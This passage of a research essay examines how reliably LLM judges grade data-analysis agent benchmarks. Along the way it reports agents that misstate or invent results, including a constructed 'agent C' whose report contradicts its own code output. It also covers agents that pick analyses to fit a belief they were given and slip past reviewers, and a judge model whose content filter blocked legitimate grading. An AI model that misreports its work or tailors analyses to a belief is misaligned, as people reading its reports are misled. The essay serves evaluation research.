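- 2: mostly solved it, with only minor errors
- 3: solved it completely and exactly

GPT-4 gave the same rating as the experts to 66.4% of its own answers, 68.9% of GPT-3.5's and 65.5% of DAAgent's. These percentages match 79, 82 and 78 answers out of 119, so there is no sign that GPT-4 was much less reliable when rating its own answers. However, agreement rates alone can't show whether its mistakes tended to favour its own answers.

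Hu and colleagues considered the average agreement of 66.9% too low, but their measure was strict, because rating an answer 2 instead of 3 counted as the same disagreement as rating it 0 instead of 3. If most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, the three models' average scores might have been fairly accurate.

The kappa for 66.9% agreement depends on how often GPT-4 and the experts used each rating, which the paper doesn't report. If both had used all four ratings equally often, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa would be 0.56. If both had given 60% of the answers a 3 and split the rest evenly among the other ratings, kappa would be 0.44. Both values are close to the averages for DAComp and StatABench, so the paper's team may have abandoned LLM judges at about the level of agreement that later rubric-based benchmarks accepted.

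### A perfect result on mostly wrong answers

The check in *DSBench* had the best result, but it provides little evidence of how the judge treats right answers. The 100 sampled answers came from GPT-3.5, which got 20.39% of all the analysis questions right when it worked alone, 20.82% in the AutoGen framework and 11.16% with OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The sample probably contained about 20 right answers, but possibly as few as 11, because it is unclear which set-up it came from.

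A sample without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result.

| Answers checked, all without error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 3% |
| 80 wrong answers | 4% |
| 20 right answers | 14% |
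| 11 right answers | 24% |

The judge could therefore be rejecting about one right answer in seven, even though people confirmed every verdict in the sample. Rejecting 14% of right answers would have lowered GPT-3.5's score by only about three points, because it had so few. An agent that actually got 70% of the questions right would lose about ten points. This error matters more now than in 2024, when the best agent scored 34%.

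GPT-3.5's wrong answers may also have been unusually easy to reject. In a failure the paper uses as an example, GPT-4o was asked how many of 1,000 voters live in a fictional district called Delta, with options from 113 to 121. It counted the ten codes assigned to each district instead of the voters, and reported that every district had ten. Any judge should be able to reject that answer. Stronger agents probably make more mistakes that are hard to judge, such as a total that is off by 0.1% because of a rounding choice or a missing row.

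Checking answers from a more accurate agent would remove much of this uncertainty without extra work. If 70 of the 100 answers had been right and the judge had made no errors, the highest plausible rate at which it rejects correct answers would have been about 4% instead of 14%.

### Errors that build up over several steps

BLADE's grader has more steps than DSBench's, and Gu and colleagues checked the steps separately. Two of them reviewed 615 outputs from several datasets and resolved their disagreements.

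| Step in BLADE's grading | Correct |
|---|---|
| Matching conceptual variables | 93% |
| Translating transformation code into single steps | 97% |
| Translating model code into a description | 97% |
| Matching statistical models | 92% |

An agent's statistical model goes through the last two steps in turn. If their errors are independent, both steps are right 0.97 × 0.92 = 89% of the time. Even if the errors are related, the error rates of 3% and 8% keep this figure between 89% and 92%. BLADE's stricter way of matching models also compares their conceptual variables, a step that is right 93% of the time. If errors in all three steps are independent, all three are right 83% of the time.

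Because each agent analyses all 12 datasets many times, random grading mistakes would partly cancel out in the final scores, but repeated ones would not. Gu and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature to zero for grading, which makes its verdicts more consistent but not more accurate. If GPT-4o fails to recognise a particular statistical model once, it will probably fail again whenever an agent submits the same code.

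GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and it had the highest score of all when it worked as an agent. The accuracy figures don't separate its own submissions from those of other models, so a small bias towards its own way of describing variables could go undetected. Such a bias would be enough to affect the ranking, because the top few scores are within two or three points of each other.

The original *DiscoveryBench* paper introduced the HMS but reported no human check of it in the main text. The 2025 version reports two. In the first, two authors reviewed 200 examples and found that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when extracting contexts, 99% when comparing them, 94% when extracting variables and 99% when scoring relationships. Multiplying these figures suggests that all four steps are right for about 89% of hypotheses, the same as for BLADE's two-step model matching.

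The HMS multiplies its component scores, so a judge's mistake can lower the result much more at one step than at another. Take a hypothesis that deserves 100 points and has three variables. If the judge overlooks one variable, the variable F1 falls from 1 to 0.8 and the hypothesis loses 20 points. If the judge extracts the wrong context and then finds no match, the hypothesis loses all 100. With error rates of 6% for variables and 3% for contexts, the average loss would be 1.2 points from variable errors and 3 points from context errors, even though the judge is better at extracting contexts.

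For the second check, three people judged 100 random pairs of hypotheses from the real test tasks, deciding which hypothesis in each pair better matched its reference. The HMS ranking agreed with the majority 95% of the time. The three people agreed closely with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.91).

This is good evidence that the HMS usually ranks the better of two hypotheses first, but much weaker evidence that its scores are accurate, because halving every score would leave the rankings unchanged. Random pairs may also include many easy choices, such as one hypothesis that matches the reference and one about the wrong variables. The paper describes the two sets of rankings as statistically the same (p < 0.001), which overstates the result. The rankings differed on five of 100 pairs, and the result only rules out agreement by chance, which would be about 50%.

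### Noise in the hypothesis match score

The same judge can also score the same hypothesis differently from one run to the next. Liu and colleagues, who tested their GenoMAS team of agents on DiscoveryBench's biology tasks, put the variation in HMS at about five points for a single run of the judge, so they averaged three runs. If the variation between runs is independent, averaging reduces it to about 5/√3, or three points.

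Some of the differences in their results are too small to distinguish from that much noise. Removing GenoMAS's code reviewer changed its score by less than one point, so the reviewer made no detectable difference. Removing guided planning lowered the score by 18 points, which is much less likely to be noise. The 5.5-point gap between the two simplest coding agents could easily be chance, because the noise in a difference between two averages is about four points. With only 11 tasks, the choice of tasks also adds uncertainty that repeated judging can't remove.

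Liu and colleagues also had their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare each reference hypothesis with itself. Its scores averaged 85 instead of 100.

One possible cause is that the judge sometimes extracts a different context from each copy and so gives no points. If this happened in three of 20 comparisons and the rest were perfect, the average would be 85. Smaller errors in the lists of variables could also lower the average this much.

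Dividing every score by 0.85 would raise GenoMAS from 29.4 to about 35, but it may not correct for this properly. The judge may make different mistakes when two hypotheses are worded differently, and some of those mistakes will raise scores. The self-match test still reveals a problem with the grading, and it costs little because it needs no human graders. Nobody seems to have published the same figure for DiscoveryBench's original GPT-4 judge, so it's hard to tell how much of the problem comes from Claude and how much from the scoring method.

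### Changing the judge

Liu and colleagues warn that their scores aren't comparable with published ones, which came from other judges. Their own comparisons are still fair, because the same judge scored every system in the same way.

A new judge can distort a comparison between papers. Suppose two judges grade answers as right or wrong, and judge B is somewhat stricter than judge A.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
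|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers accepted | 98% | 88% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 2% | 5% |
| Score for an agent that is really right 60% of the time | 59.6% | 54.8% |
| Score for an agent that is really right 65% of the time | 64.4% | 59.0% |

Either judge, used for both agents, would rank them correctly. But if one paper used judge A for the first agent and a later paper used judge B for the second, readers would see a slight decline, from 59.6% to 59.0%, instead of a five-point improvement. Judge B would still seem reliable in a validation study, since its raw agreement with the truth on the first agent's answers would be 91%.

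Real judges can differ by more than this, as GPT-5's range of almost 18 points on *DAComp* showed.

*HypoKG* (2026) measured the difference on a much larger sample. It tests how well language models generate biomedical hypotheses, not how well they analyse datasets, but it also has LLM judges score the results with a rubric based on experts' criteria. Two judges scored 13,200 hypotheses. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.776 and differed by an average of 2.10 points on a 25-point scale, or about eight points out of 100. The judges agreed most about whether an experiment could test a hypothesis and least about whether its claims were in proportion to the evidence, which is also central to judging a data-analysis report.

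The correlation alone would have been misleading, because a constant difference between judges doesn't affect it. If one judge had scored every hypothesis five points higher than the other, the correlation would still have been 1.

*HypoKG* also shows how hard it is to treat every model equally. To stop models from grading themselves, it used GPT-4o as the main judge for every model except GPT-4o, whose hypotheses Qwen3-235B graded. This prevents self-favouring, but GPT-4o's main score comes from a different judge than the other models' scores. The second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored all the hypotheses, providing a common scale. Claude Sonnet was also considered as a judge, but in an initial test its content filter blocked it from grading 14% of the biochemical hypotheses. A benchmark would have to leave those answers out or count them as failures, and either choice would affect the scores.

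Benchmarks can't always keep their original judge, since AI companies eventually withdraw old models. The best solution is to save the agents' answers and have the new judge regrade them. Rerunning the old agents works less well, because their answers may change along with the grades. Without either step, new scores are comparable only with others from the same judge.

### How well people agree with each other

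A judge can't fully agree with people who disagree among themselves. Suppose two experts grade 100 answers and give the same verdict on 80. On the other 20, a judge can match only one of them, so its average agreement with the two experts can't exceed 90%. If two people agree on a fraction p of the answers, the limit is (1 + p) / 2.

A more realistic target is for the judge to agree with each expert as often as the experts agree with each other, which in this case is 80% of the time. The judge would be about as good as a third expert, at least by this measure. The same 80% agreement would be poor on a task where experts agree 98% of the time.

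GPT-4's 66.9% agreement with experts in the InfiAgent-DABench pilot is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts gave the same rating. If experts agreed with each other about 70% of the time, GPT-4 was nearly as consistent with them as they were with each other, but if they agreed 95% of the time, it was a poor judge. The kappas of 0.41 and 0.51 for rubric-based grading need the same comparison, because two experts might not agree much better on a vague criterion, such as whether a report draws insightful conclusions.

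DiscoveryBench's ranking test does allow this comparison. If each position in the pair won about half the time, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 95% or 96% of the pairs. The HMS agreed with the majority 95% of the time, about as often as one annotator agreed with another.

BLADE's two reviewers settled on a single verdict for each output before GPT-4o's verdicts were compared with theirs. Their initial disagreements therefore didn't limit GPT-4o's score, which could in principle have reached 100%. The same is true of the 200 examples in DiscoveryBench. The resulting percentages are easier to read, but difficult cases are counted as if they had clear answers. Reporting how often the reviewers disagreed at first would show how many such cases there were.

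BLADE doesn't use its LLM judge for the most contentious question, whether a variable is justifiable. Its experts objected to about one in five of the variables their colleagues had chosen, and a judge deciding that question would have faced the same disagreement. GPT-4o only has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same variable. Its 93% accuracy on that narrower task isn't evidence that it would agree with experts about which variables belong in an analysis.

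## Where each grader rejects valid analyses or accepts unsupported ones

Most of the graders described so far can reject a valid analysis, accept a conclusion that the agent's own analysis doesn't support, or both, as a constructed example shows.

Suppose a benchmark asks whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Its reference answer is an odds ratio of 1.31, the human teams' median, and a statistically significant positive relationship. Three invented agents answer the question:

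- Agent A fits a logistic regression that controls for position and age. It gets an odds ratio of 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.57) and reports a significant positive relationship.
- Agent B fits a logistic regression that controls for position, height and goals scored. It gets 1.18 (0.98 to 1.42) and reports no significant relationship.
- Agent C runs exactly the same code as agent B and also gets 1.18, but it reports an odds ratio of 1.31 and a significant positive relationship.

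The first two analyses are valid. Agent C's report misstates its own results, perhaps because the language model recalled the published study. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the data, and others invented their results.

| Grader (constructed example) | A: valid, matches the reference | B: valid, different controls | C: conclusion contradicts its own output |
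|---|---|---|---|
| InfiAgent-DABench, exact match | Accepts | Rejects, because 1.18 isn't 1.31 | Accepts, because 1.31 matches |
| QRData, 3% band | Accepts | Rejects, because 1.18 is outside 1.27 to 1.35 | Accepts |
| DSBench, analysis judge | True | False, because the answers differ in meaning | True |
| DSBench, modelling score | Can't grade an odds ratio | Can't grade an odds ratio | Can't grade an odds ratio |
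| DiscoveryBench, hypothesis match score | 100 | 0, because the relationship differs | 100 |
| BLADE | Credit for every listed decision | Credit for every listed decision | Same score as B, because the code is the same |
| DAComp, rubric | Full accuracy points | Credit if a path or the judge's general principles cover its controls | Accuracy points, unless the judge notices the mismatch in the agent's log |
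| StatABench, general criteria | Credit if the report is convincing | Credit if the report is convincing | Credit if the report is convincing, because the judge doesn't see the code |

Agents A and C report the same result, so a grader that reads only the final answer must give them the same verdict. Agents B and C run the same code, so BLADE must give them the same score. If BLADE's experts hadn't listed goals scored as a control, only two of each agent's three control variables would match, and both agents would lose the same amount of precision. To grade all three agents correctly, a grader has to accept agent B's controls as valid and compare agent C's report with its output, and none of the four original benchmarks does both.

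InfiAgent-DABench's rejection of agent B is partly justified, because its question would have named the control variables and agent B would have ignored that instruction. This justification doesn't always apply to the other benchmarks that reject agent B, because their questions may leave the choice of control variables open.

### Comparing the conclusion with the evidence

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 check whether an agent has evidence for its claims, though they don't all define evidence the same way. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a system that gives agents tools, sources and rules for analysing brain scans. One of the paper's tests, a set of 50 open-ended questions, counts a claim as grounded only if a judge can find the source the agent cites and the source fully supports the claim.

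Three language models judged every claim that came with a reference, and a claim counted as grounded if at least two of them passed it. Claims without a reference counted as failures. The share of grounded claims rose from 4.6% without Brain Researcher to 22.0% with it (95% confidence interval 16.8% to 27.2%). About half of the claims made with Brain Researcher had no reference, so their grounded share could not have gone much above 49%. Most references that failed were about something else (65%) or supported only part of the claim (28%).

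The team then checked a random 20% of the scored results from its benchmarks by hand and confirmed 261 of 272 verdicts (96%). All 11 disagreements were among the 245 verdicts on grounding. In nine of them, the judge had labeled a source unrelated when it arguably gave partial support, so the judges were, if anything, slightly too strict.

The audit may overstate the judges' reliability, because people compared their own assessments with verdicts the judges had already recorded. The judges agreed only moderately with one another on answers produced with Brain Researcher (Fleiss' kappa of 0.50). GPT-5.5 accepted 31% of claims, while the other two judges accepted 21% and 22%.

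This test might not catch agent C, because it compares claims with cited sources and not with the agent's own calculations. Agent C could cite the original soccer study, which reports a median odds ratio of 1.31, and a judge could correctly find that the source supports the number.

In another part of the Brain Researcher project, a collaborator wanted to know whether schizophrenia affects connections between brain networks more than connections within them. The agent analysed the data in many ways but counted every result with p below 0.05 as support, even when the difference went in the opposite direction, so nearly all the results appeared to support the hypothesis. The automated review missed the mistake, and a person found it by reading the code and results. After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. These were all the comparisons made with two of the four connectivity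 measures.

Bertran and colleagues had a similar problem in under 1% of their analyses. The agent got the direction wrong, for example by reporting support for the hypothesis when its estimate pointed the other way. Their AI auditor didn't catch these errors consistently, so the team fixed them with a short program that compared the sign of the estimate with the predicted direction. Chen and colleagues also added a direction check after their error. Both cases suggest using ordinary code for any part of the comparison that can be reduced to a rule, even if a language model handles the rest.

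#### Tracing each claim back to the data

VeriGraph, the system by Jin and colleagues, has the agent record its evidence as it works. VeriGraph's software tracks which variables each calculation uses. The agent can attach a written claim to an existing variable in its program, or derive a new claim from earlier ones and explain the step. A reader can follow the links from the final answer back to the raw data.

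VeriGraph-8B had evidence for 87.61% of its claims, compared with 78.52% for GPT-5.4, the next best. Part of this lead comes from the measure itself, which counts only evidence that a system exposes, because VeriGraph is designed mainly to expose evidence. The software checks that a variable exists, but not that the claim describes it correctly. Agent C could attach "the odds ratio is 1.31" to a variable that contains 1.18. The software would accept this claim, though a person or a judge who checked the variable could easily find the mismatch.

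*SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison part of the score. The benchmark has 100 cases from 27 published articles. For each case, the agent submits code, numerical results, a figure and a list of separate claims. The grader runs the code and checks each link from data to transformation to result to claim. It also checks that the figure shows the same numbers as the results. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model helps only with differences in wording and scope.

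A claim can score no higher than its lowest-scoring link. If four links score 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.2, the claim gets at most 0.2, even though their average is about 0.78. Agent C's result was 1.18 but it claimed 1.31, so the link between the result and the claim would fail, and good code earlier in the chain couldn't make up for it.

The benchmark also stores alternative methods and grades each claim using whichever approved path gives it the best score. Agent B could therefore get full credit, but only if the curators had approved its choice of controls. Like BLADE, the benchmark depends on having a complete list.

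A grader that reads only an agent's written conclusion can accept a faulty analysis. In one case, the agent must estimate how extreme heat affects the workload of food-delivery workers, using a regression that gives the estimate and its confidence limits on a logarithmic scale. The agent could convert the estimate to a percentage but not the limits. Its text could still give the correct 18.0% increase and interval, while its saved results and figure showed the wrong interval.

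Liu and colleagues tested 11 combinations of agents and models. The best one completed the entire chain without a fault in 18.0% of cases, and none scored above 62.6% with partial credit. The strict score also counts faults in figures, so it doesn't mean that 82% of conclusions were unsupported. Agents' claims agreed with their own results about as often when those results were wrong (91.0%) as when they were right (91.8%). A check for internal consistency would catch agent C, but it would accept an agent that accurately reported the output of faulty code.

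#### When the code is wrong but the report is sound

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analyses with several stages, found that reading only the code can produce the opposite error. At some points the agent faces a "NO-GO" decision, where the usual calculation is invalid and the agent shouldn't act on it. Experts read a sample of the reports in a "blinded" review, which presumably means they didn't know which agent had written each report or how the automatic scorer had graded it.

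The sample included 32 NO-GO decisions that agents had failed, judging by the execution record of what they ran. In 17 of these, the report drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended something the evidence had ruled out. In the other 15, the agent left the invalid number out of its report or used an alternative that the experts accepted. A grader that read only the execution record would have failed all 32.

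After weighting the sample to represent all NO-GO decisions, *DMAIC-Bench* reported accuracy of 17% when graded by the execution record and 50% when graded by the experts. In 47% of these decisions (interval 31% to 61%), agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports. The sample is small, but even 31% would be a serious problem for people who read only the report. When the calculation was valid, the execution record instead overstated accuracy, at 90% compared with the experts' 75%.

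*DSAEval* found reports with results that the agent's code had never produced. *BioDSA-1K* (Wang, Danek and Sun, 2025) scores whether an agent's evidence fits its conclusion. It also includes biomedical hypotheses that the available data can't settle, which an agent would get wrong if it agreed with every plausible claim.

### Faulty reference answers and ambiguous questions

A grader can also reject a valid analysis because the reference answer is wrong or the question has more than one reasonable meaning. Nie and colleagues reviewed every item in InfiAgent-DABench before using it. One question asks whether vaccination rates differ between countries that use different vaccines, and requires a yes-or-no answer and a p-value. The stored answer contains only "no", so a grader has nothing to compare the p-value with. Nie and colleagues also removed a QRData question about cause and effect in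 which options A and B were both "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain".

If the cleaned version has about 181 questions and was drawn from all 257 public ones, it leaves out around 30%. That share includes questions removed because at least three of five models had answered them correctly without the data, so it isn't an error rate for the reference answers.

Withholding the data reduced performance by 86.8% on InfiAgent-DABench, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. If these are relative reductions, models kept more than half their usual DiscoveryBench score without the data. This fits the finding that many of DiscoveryBench's biology questions reveal most of the answer. Many QRData questions are multiple-choice, so guessing probably explains part of the smaller drop there.

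Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of the reference answers in DSBench or the decision sets in BLADE. The closest evidence for DSBench comes from BixBench, whose judge also compares open answers with an expert's solution. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) examines 17 questions that experts had revised in Verified-50, a checked subset of BixBench. If the subset has 50 questions, as its name suggests, experts revised about a third of them.

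Those 17 questions had 24 faults, 21 of them in the instructions. One question asked which biological pathways a set of genes belonged to, but didn't specify which of two common methods to use. Another omitted the requirement to control for sex. The reference answer to a third was wrong, partly because the analysis behind it hadn't controlled for batch, meaning which samples a laboratory had processed together.

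Adding "control for sex" to a question makes the grading fairer, but the agent no longer decides whether to control for sex. InfiAgent-DABench's constraints remove decisions in the same way. A benchmark can instead accept more than one answer. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) recommends this for some of the 205 BixBench tasks it reviews, and strict grading only for questions that have a single answer.

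One of its examples is a question about genes whose activity changes "across all comparisons". The phrase could mean genes that change in every comparison or in at least one. Suppose one comparison finds 100 genes, another finds 80, and 50 appear in both. The answer is 50 under the first reading and 130 under the second, and a grader could easily store both numbers.

The same review found tasks in which the reference answer didn't match the result of rerunning the analysis. Some of the differences came from updates to software or outside databases, so a reference answer can become wrong after the benchmark comes out, even if it was originally correct.

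The largest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), covers far more than data analysis. It used an automated system to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and found major problems in 25.7% and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major problems was 13.2% in mathematics, where questions usually have definite numerical answers, and 41.5% in medicine. These figures can't be applied directly to the four benchmarks here, and the automated auditor will have made some mistakes. But we would expect this difference between fields if tasks that depend on judgement are harder to specify.

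Even a few faulty reference answers matter when scores are high. The 11 questions that Picariello and colleagues dropped from InfiAgent-DABench for faulty reference answers make up about 4% of the total, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.1 and the top-scoring model on the cleaned version. Such checks also miss reference answers that are well formed but statistically wrong, such as one based on the mistaken rule for labelling a relationship "nonlinear".

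### One dataset, many AI analysts

Agents given the same data and question disagree much as human analysts do. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on a single task and found that two models could reach different conclusions. The models wrote their code in one attempt, without seeing any results, so larger experiments with full agents are more informative.

Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude Code agents use ten years of trading data on a stock-market fund to estimate the yearly change in six features of the market. For some features, one ordinary analytic choice could reverse the answer.

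| Feature of the market | Choice | Median trend with each option |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Measure it in dollars or in shares | +6.1% or −4.6% a year |
| Market efficiency, measured by autocorrelation | Ignore or keep the sign of the correlation | +1.6% or −0.6% a year |

The fund's trading volume can reasonably be measured in shares or in dollars, but these measure slightly different things. If the fund's price rises while people trade fewer shares, the dollar volume can still go up. A benchmark that stored only one of these trends as its reference answer would fail every agent that chose the other measure.

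The choice of reference could decide which company's model looked better. Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage of the experiment with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, and 34 of them (97%) measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents (40%). If the reference had used shares, a larger proportion of Codex agents would have started with the expected measure. This gap would look like a difference in ability, although the question did not specify which measure to use.

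Models from the same company can differ just as much. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents that used Claude Sonnet chose autocorrelation, while every agent that used Claude Opus chose another standard measure, the variance ratio.

In other respects, the agents were too similar. All 150 Claude agents estimated the trend by fitting a straight line with ordinary regression, whereas 58% of teams in the human study that the experiment copied calculated relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged regression. Even so, a benchmark designer who used only AI analyses to list acceptable methods could miss the method that most human teams chose.

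Describing the method in detail removes much of the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method from the soccer study and let them depart from it if they saw a good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result. This supports specifying the method, as InfiAgent-DABench does, when the aim is to test whether an agent can carry it out.

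#### Published findings as reference answers

DiscoveryBench takes most of its reference answers from published papers, which makes sense only if other valid analyses would usually agree with them. Gao and Xiao tested that assumption on ten studies from a management journal, using their system of cooperating agents. After reproducing each paper's main estimate, the system ran 1,755 combinations of the analysis choices it hadn't rejected as invalid. A combination counted as supporting the published conclusion if its estimate had the same sign and p was below 0.05.

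In nine of the ten papers, most combinations gave a main effect with the same sign as the paper's. But in seven papers, fewer than a third of the combinations supported the full conclusion, and in two of those none did. A benchmark that stored "a significant positive effect" as the reference would therefore reject many analyses that this system accepted, far more than a benchmark that stored only the direction.

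The results don't show that 70% of published findings are fragile, because the team picked some of the papers deliberately and an AI agent decided which choices were valid and how to calculate the p-values. The agent often chose stricter methods than the original researchers had. In three papers it rated the researchers' main choice as invalid, and specialists might disagree with those ratings.

#### Defensible analyses chosen to fit a belief

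Agents can also reach different conclusions because of what they expect to find. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each of 160 agents one of four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question, half the agents received a short statement of one belief, and half received a statement of the opposing belief. All were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, then chose one to report.

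On the immigration question, agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report positive effects and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report negative ones. The average gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views on the same data. A smaller gap remained after the team shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, so the agents' choices must have created that remaining gap.

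The pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results moved apart as they decided what to try next, and the gap grew further when they chose which model to report. For example, when a simple regression showed a negative effect, an anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence. A pro-immigration agent got almost the same result and added controls for differences between countries, which is also reasonable.

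Bertran and colleagues found that beliefs had a weaker effect. Telling agents a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed their conclusions only modestly, while encouraging them to search for support caused the large shifts. Each agent in the newer experiment had to fit 100 models, which may have given its beliefs more opportunity to influence the result.

Reviewers passed most of the belief-driven analyses. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields checked 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and 31 (78%) passed by majority vote. The reviewers saw a summary of the reported model, about as detailed as a published paper would give, but not the 99 models the agent had left out.

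These reviews are weaker evidence of quality than the pass rates suggest. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict on only 28 of the 40 analyses, fewer than the 31 it would have matched by passing every analysis.

To detect the selection, a grader would need the full record of what the agent tried, or some idea of what other analysts would have found. Checking the conclusion against the code wouldn't reveal it. Each agent could report its chosen model accurately, and every decision in that model could be on BLADE's list.

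Miao and colleagues propose the second approach. Their m-value is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would produce a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run many analyses and recording every result. When they applied it to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range.

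That could mean that some researchers selected unusual results, or that the agents explored too few methods. If agents overlook approaches that people commonly use, as they did in the stock-market experiment, an ordinary human analysis can look extreme.
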